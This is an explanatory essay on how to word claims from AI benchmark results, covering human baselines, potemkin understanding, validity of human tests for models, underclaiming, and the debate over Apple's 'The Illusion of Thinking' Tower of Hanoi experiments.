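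SuperGLUE's human scores come from several studies that used different methods. Tedeschi and colleagues found that on seven of the benchmark's ten test sets (eight tasks and two diagnostic sets), people had answered only part of the test that systems took. The share was smallest on BoolQ, where people answered 3% of the test, or 100 items. They scored 89%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. The human score has a 95% interval of about six points either way, so the sample is too small to show that the system was better.

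Hourly pay for the workers who produced the human scores ranged from $3.60 for ReCoRD, a reading task, to $23.75 for the tasks on which SuperGLUE's makers collected the scores themselves. Pay for one task was not reported. Tedeschi and colleagues suspected that low pay had lowered some human scores. This is plausible but untested, since workers on different pay also did different tasks. Mistakes in the answer key may also favour systems, which can learn a dataset's patterns from its training examples.

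Some items had no clear right answer. The researchers gave 25 people at a language technology conference six items from WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two contexts. One item compared "line" in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". The accepted answer is that the sense is the same, but 14 of the 25 said it was different.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't justify calling these systems superhuman, and didn't show that people were better either. SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE no longer separate strong systems, so measuring human performance on them more carefully would reveal little about current models.

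### What newer benchmarks report

Reports on many newer benchmarks leave out the conditions of the human test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of the 49 that had a human baseline, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. Readers of the other reports can't tell whether people had 24 seconds or an hour to answer a question. The audit covers one collection of image benchmarks, so its proportions may not hold for tests of language alone.

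*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, asks for most of the missing details. Developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what conditions they worked under. Developers who call the participants experts should name their fields, since an expert in one branch of biology may be a novice in another. They should also describe any important difference between the human test and the model's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and give another point of comparison.

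Full reporting of a human baseline helps readers judge the comparison with a model, but it doesn't make the baseline fair. A buyer choosing between a model and trained staff needs to know how trained staff score with their usual time and tools, and even a well-documented crowdworker score doesn't show that.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

Even with a careful human baseline, the same score on the same items may support different conclusions about a person and a model. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen.

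An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept. It still works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one good question will expose it.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept is a rule that sorts every relevant example into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S that rules out every human misunderstanding:

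if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no human would. It could then answer every question on a test correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

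To measure how often this happens, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also gave wrong answers about 27% of the time when sorting examples into valid and invalid, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

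The experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human baseline for the tasks that involve using a concept. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one. Some of the psychology items were Reddit posts that experts had labelled, and a person who knows the definition of a bias might disagree with the label. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The gap between defining and using a concept is still a good reason not to treat a model's correct definition as proof that it can use the concept.

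Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stricter than their own definitions require. A test can work for models as long as every misunderstanding a model might have leads to a wrong answer on some item, even if no person shares that misunderstanding. Test makers could therefore study how models go wrong and add items that detect those misunderstandings, though they may miss some. In this study, adding a few questions that required models to use a concept, as well as define it, improved the prediction only modestly.

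Mancoridis and colleagues also accept narrower claims, for example that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source.

### Validating human tests afresh for models

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against evaluating AI with tests designed for people, including school exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Psychologists choose and score the items using answers from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults, and have no evidence that the items work the same way outside that group.

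The technical term for working in the same way is measurement invariance. Suppose that X is the answer to an item and ξ is the trait that the item is meant to measure. A factor model of the answer is

X = α + λξ + error

where α is the item's starting level and λ is its loading on the trait. Under full invariance, people and models with the same ξ would have the same distribution of answers. If λ is high for people and close to zero for models, a model's answer contains almost no information about the trait, even when its score looks normal.

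A model could get an ordinary human score on a personality test even if its answers don't depend on what the items are about. Suppose the answers run from 1 to 5 and half of the items are reversed, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for sociability. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Average human scores on the traits in one such test run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model appears to have an ordinary personality. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern of constant answers in models trained to follow instructions.

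Ability tests are harder to pass by accident, but developers can prepare for them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that a programmer who knows what kinds of puzzles an intelligence test contains can work out the solutions and write them into the program. The program's high score would then reflect the programmer's intelligence.

Sühr and colleagues argue that reading a model's score as a human trait is unwarranted "unless the construct and measurement model are re-validated" for language models. This argument is less sweeping than their paper's title, since it allows researchers to keep the items and collect new evidence. For a reading exam, researchers could give the items to many models and check whether the items that correlate for people also correlate for models. They could then test whether the scores predict how well models handle other reading tasks, and add items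 for mistakes that only models make. The exam might measure something useful in models that differs from what it measures in people.

Some comparisons between a model's score and a human score need more support than others. The claim "The model got more of these questions right than 90% of candidates" requires the same questions, conditions and scoring, but it doesn't assume that the exam measures the same trait in both. "The model reads better than 90% of candidates" does assume this, as does a licensing decision that relies on it. For example, a medical exam may not test whether a candidate can get a frightened patient to describe symptoms, because human candidates also have to show this in clinical training, which a model that passes the exam has not had.

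Researchers who want to validate an exam for use on models have no obvious population of models to sample. Many models are variants of a few originals, and developers keep releasing new ones that may fail in new ways. An exam validated on last year's models would need at least a partial check on this year's.

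## Wording a claim that the evidence supports

A writer who has made these checks still has to put the result into words. A full report of a score, here for an invented model, looks like this:

> In May 2026 the developer of model X tested version 2.1 on the corrected edition of benchmark Y, with five worked examples in the prompt and no tools. The model gave exactly the accepted answer to 91.2% of 1,000 questions (95% interval 89.4% to 93.0%), compared with 88.0% for version 2.0 under the same conditions.

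A well-worded claim about a benchmark score names the model and version, the date, the benchmark and its version, the prompt and tools, the metric, the uncertainty, a comparison, and who ran the test. A news story may have to put some of this in a note, but leaving out a detail can mislead readers. For example, "on SQuAD" is too vague because the same system design scored almost 20 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1.

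When a score comes from the model's developer, the claim should include "according to its developer". *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat the documents companies publish with new models as advertising. It criticises a write-up of Anthropic's Claude Mythos for doing little more than restating the company's claims. A developer's figure may well be correct, as the post allows, but the developer also chose which figures to publish.

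### What each verb commits the writer to

The verb "scored" describes one past event, the model's performance on the benchmark. "Answers", in the present tense, describes a habit, so readers will expect the model to answer questions from outside the benchmark too. "Understands" is an explanation of that habit. "Will help" is a prediction about people who use the system, and supporting it requires a comparison with people who don't. Benchmark papers rarely include one. In the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

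"Can" is ambiguous. One success makes "the model can solve olympiad problems" literally true, but many readers will take it to mean that the model usually solves them. "Solved four of the six problems at the first attempt" avoids the ambiguity. "Cannot" is a much stronger claim than "did not", since it covers every other prompt and tool someone might try.

A claim can also overstate what a system covers. When a US city added machine translation to its text-to-911 service, the press release told residents they could now text "in their native language". Court and colleagues found no press coverage that listed the 55 supported languages, which left out some of the county's most common ones. Messages in non-Latin scripts worked only through one phone company. One local report presented the service as a replacement for interpreters, though the call centre's staff prefer voice calls, for which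 the city already provides interpreters. The press release could have said, accurately and at almost the same length, "Residents can now text 911 in 55 languages, listed here, though calling is better if it is safe".

### Three claims rewritten

Suppose a writer claims that "the system understands language" because of a high GLUE average, such as the 88.4 that the best system had reached by July 2019. The writer can replace "understands language" with what the system did, describe the tasks, and give the human score and who produced it. The writer also needs to include the result that points the other way. The strongest sentence the evidence supports is then: "The best system averaged 88.4 on GLUE's nine English labelling and rating tasks, slightly above briefly trained crowdworkers (87.1), but systems remained far behind people on GLUE's diagnostic sentences."

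A stronger sentence, such as "The system can usually tell what follows from an English sentence," would need good scores on the items that a hypothesis-only baseline misses, on pairs like those in HANS, and on new kinds of text. Nine similar tasks in one language can't support the original sentence.

**"The new model has better common sense."** If the evidence is a rise from 80% to 86% on HellaSwag, it supports this sentence instead: "With the same prompt and scoring, the new model picked the accepted ending for 86% of HellaSwag's passages, up from 80% for the old one." The gain may have little to do with common sense, since a small model trained on the endings alone picked the right one 87% of the time. Training on example problems from the benchmark could also have raised the score, as *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out.

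To make a stronger claim, the writer would need to know that the gain remained after both models had the same preparation, and that it also appeared on items that can't be solved from the endings alone. The new model would also have to do better on other tests of everyday knowledge, chosen in advance, because scores on commonsense benchmarks predict scores on only some of those tests. The writer could then say that the model "did better on several different tests of everyday knowledge". "Better common sense" would still suggest that the tests measure a single ability, which they may not.

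If a model got 90% on MedQA, the evidence supports the sentence "The model chose the accepted answer to 90% of the medical licensing questions in MedQA." However it is worded, that score is not evidence that the chatbot is safe to consult. In the randomised trial with members of the public, models that did well on such questions did not help their users choose the right level of care.

Calling a system "safe" is a claim about rare events, so supporting it takes many observations. If nothing goes seriously wrong in n independent consultations, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The physicians who watched AMIE's 98 conversations never had to stop one on safety grounds, which is compatible with a rate as high as about 3 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consultations without a serious failure.

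The writer also has to say what the chatbot is safer than. Court and colleagues note that people often compare machine translation with no language help, although the legal standard is a qualified interpreter. For a chatbot, the comparison might be a search engine, a nurse's advice line or waiting until morning. A trial that compared missed emergencies between chatbot users and people using one of these alternatives could support a claim such as "users missed fewer emergencies than people who used a search engine". Without such a trial, the evidence supports neither "safe to consult" nor "dangerous to consult".

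### Old failures cited against new systems

Researchers also make the opposite mistake. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, described how they imply that the best current systems are less capable than they are. A common way is to cite the failure of an old system as if it applied to new ones. Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, which added decoy sentences to SQuAD passages, is Bowman's main example. A 2020 paper cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems", but those had already improved a great deal:

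| System | Year | F1, original passages | F1, one random decoy | F1, worst of several decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

A random decoy lowered ReasoNet's score by 31 points and XLNet's by 12. It was fair to say in 2019 that newer systems lost far fewer points to decoys but still lost some, so it would also have been wrong to claim that decoys no longer mattered.

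Part of the problem is that studies of failures take time. Bowman randomly sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, from 2018. A reader of that literature would have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. The difference could be large. On one commonsense test in SuperGLUE, BERT scored slightly below chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Ten papers and a few quotations are too few to establish how common the error is, but the delay is a good reason to check the date of any reported failure.

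Bowman also criticised claims based on low scores on test sets made only of items that some model got wrong. Even a careful person can disagree with the majority label on some items, and could score zero on a set made only of those items.

Claims that a system doesn't understand language can also go too far, and they need a definition of "understand" as much as positive claims do. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if meaning is defined as a connection between language and something outside it. But under that definition, a translation system could have a detailed internal model of the world, use it to interpret every sentence, and still have no access to meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well a system will translate, though later papers cited it as if it could.

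Bowman gave two reasons not to understate what systems can do. People who run a useful but biased system can see that it works, so if researchers tell them it understands nothing, they may ignore those researchers' warnings about its biases. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for the effects of capable systems if they underestimate what those systems can do.

Bowman's remedy is a rule that writers who report a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. Bowman proposed no matching rule for successes because developers routinely repeat those with each new model, while hardly anyone repeats the failures.

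### What a flaw or a failure can refute

A flaw in a benchmark removes evidence that a model has an ability, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks it. Because HellaSwag's endings contain cues to the correct answer, a report can say "this score doesn't show that the model has common sense", but not "the model has no common sense". The second claim would require evidence that the model fails on items without the cues.

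A single genuine failure refutes the claim that a model always answers a certain kind of question correctly, but it is hardly evidence against the claim that the model usually does. If a model answers 90% of these questions correctly, a random sample of 20 will include at least one failure 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Twelve failures in 20 would be strong evidence against the 90% figure. A screenshot of one failure is very weak evidence against it, especially if the person who posted it tried many questions first. Similarly, one success refutes the claim that a model never answers such questions correctly, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

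### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, some of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size, and reported a failure that many people took as a verdict on AI. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

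Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly always right on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks. As the number of disks grew, its accuracy and that of the other models fell almost to zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Near the point of failure, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

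Others dropped the "may". TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* said that what passes for reasoning is "often just advanced autocomplete with extra steps". In Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a narrower claim than the title of his article, *A knockout blow for LLMs*. He wrote that the models failed to reason "reliably" beyond the kinds of problem they had trained on. His comments on the paper helped prompt *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply on the Alignment Forum.

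Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three objections:

- Long solutions take up a lot of output, and models sometimes stopped early and said that they were doing so to save space.
- In another puzzle, River Crossing, the larger versions had no solution. Actors and their agents cross in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, but the scoring program counted every such item as a failure.
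- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, several models usually wrote a correct one.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those items. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about output length explains much less. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. With eight disks, the models also tended to make their first mistake around move 40. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have recalled it. Lawsen acknowledged running few trials.

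Later experiments partly supported both sides. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at about eight disks. But it had little trouble with most solvable versions of River Crossing, including those with a two-person boat, the size used in the three-pair puzzle. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for at most eight disks and never reached that limit, so the output limit was not the main cause of failure.

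The steepness of the fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability and that one mistake ruins the solution:

| Disks | Moves | Solved, if 99% of moves are right | Solved, if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size, would seem to collapse between five and ten disks. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Still, a sharp fall in accuracy isn't enough to distinguish a model that lacks a method from one that has a method but sometimes makes mistakes.

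In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argued that the failures were slips in execution. They gave models a complete plan for a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and models still failed when the task was long enough. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, whereas DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, failed within four. They concluded that such failures are not evidence of an inability to reason. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also reports that accuracy collapses on long Tower of Hanoi sequences, even when the prompt gives an explicit rule for each move.

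Whether a slip counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, define it as keeping every step valid until the goal is reached, so by that definition a slip is a failure. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and reported that accuracy still fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. They took abrupt falls as a sign of pattern matching, although the table above uses their own formula for long solutions. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems, which are related to another of Apple's puzzles.

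The biggest change came from building a system around the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to a fairly small model chose one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led by k votes. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

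pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 100 million moves. The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, so the result is evidence about carrying out a plan rather than making one. A report should also name the whole system, because both "a small language model solved a million-move puzzle" and "language models can't get past ten disks" would be misleading.

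The original experiment supports a claim such as "In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without tools, nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost never with ten." A broader claim about reasoning models would require testing current models on many kinds of short, solvable, unfamiliar problems. The claims "AI can't reason" and "the failures were only a formatting problem" both go far beyond the evidence.

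### Which checks to make first

When time is short, it makes sense to start with checks that cost little and often change the sentence. The times below are rough.

| Time | Check | Strongest wording if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Find the original report and note the model, version, date, conditions and tester | "According to its developer, the model scored 91% on benchmark Y" |
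| 1 hour | Read 30 random items with their answers; look up the score for guessing and who the human test takers were | "It chose the accepted answer to 91% of a set of school science questions" |
| An afternoon | Look for published audits, partial-input baselines, changed items and new items, tried on similar models | "It also did about as well on new questions of the same kind" |
| A few days | Try 100 random cases from the intended use, and have someone who knows the job mark them | "It found the right date on 94 of 100 of our claim forms" |

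The afternoon's search supports the sentence in its row only if it finds that somebody has tested this model on new questions. If it finds no such test, the writer should keep the wording from the row above, because the lack of a published problem may only mean that nobody has looked.

Anyone assessing a reported failure should spend the first ten minutes on Bowman's three points and the next few trying an item or two by hand. In the case of River Crossing, looking up when the puzzle has a solution would have exposed the impossible items before headlines about them were published.

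None of these checks is enough to support a claim that a model "understands", "reasons" or "is safe". A journalist with only ten minutes can still write an accurate headline, such as "New model gets 91% on school science test, developer says".
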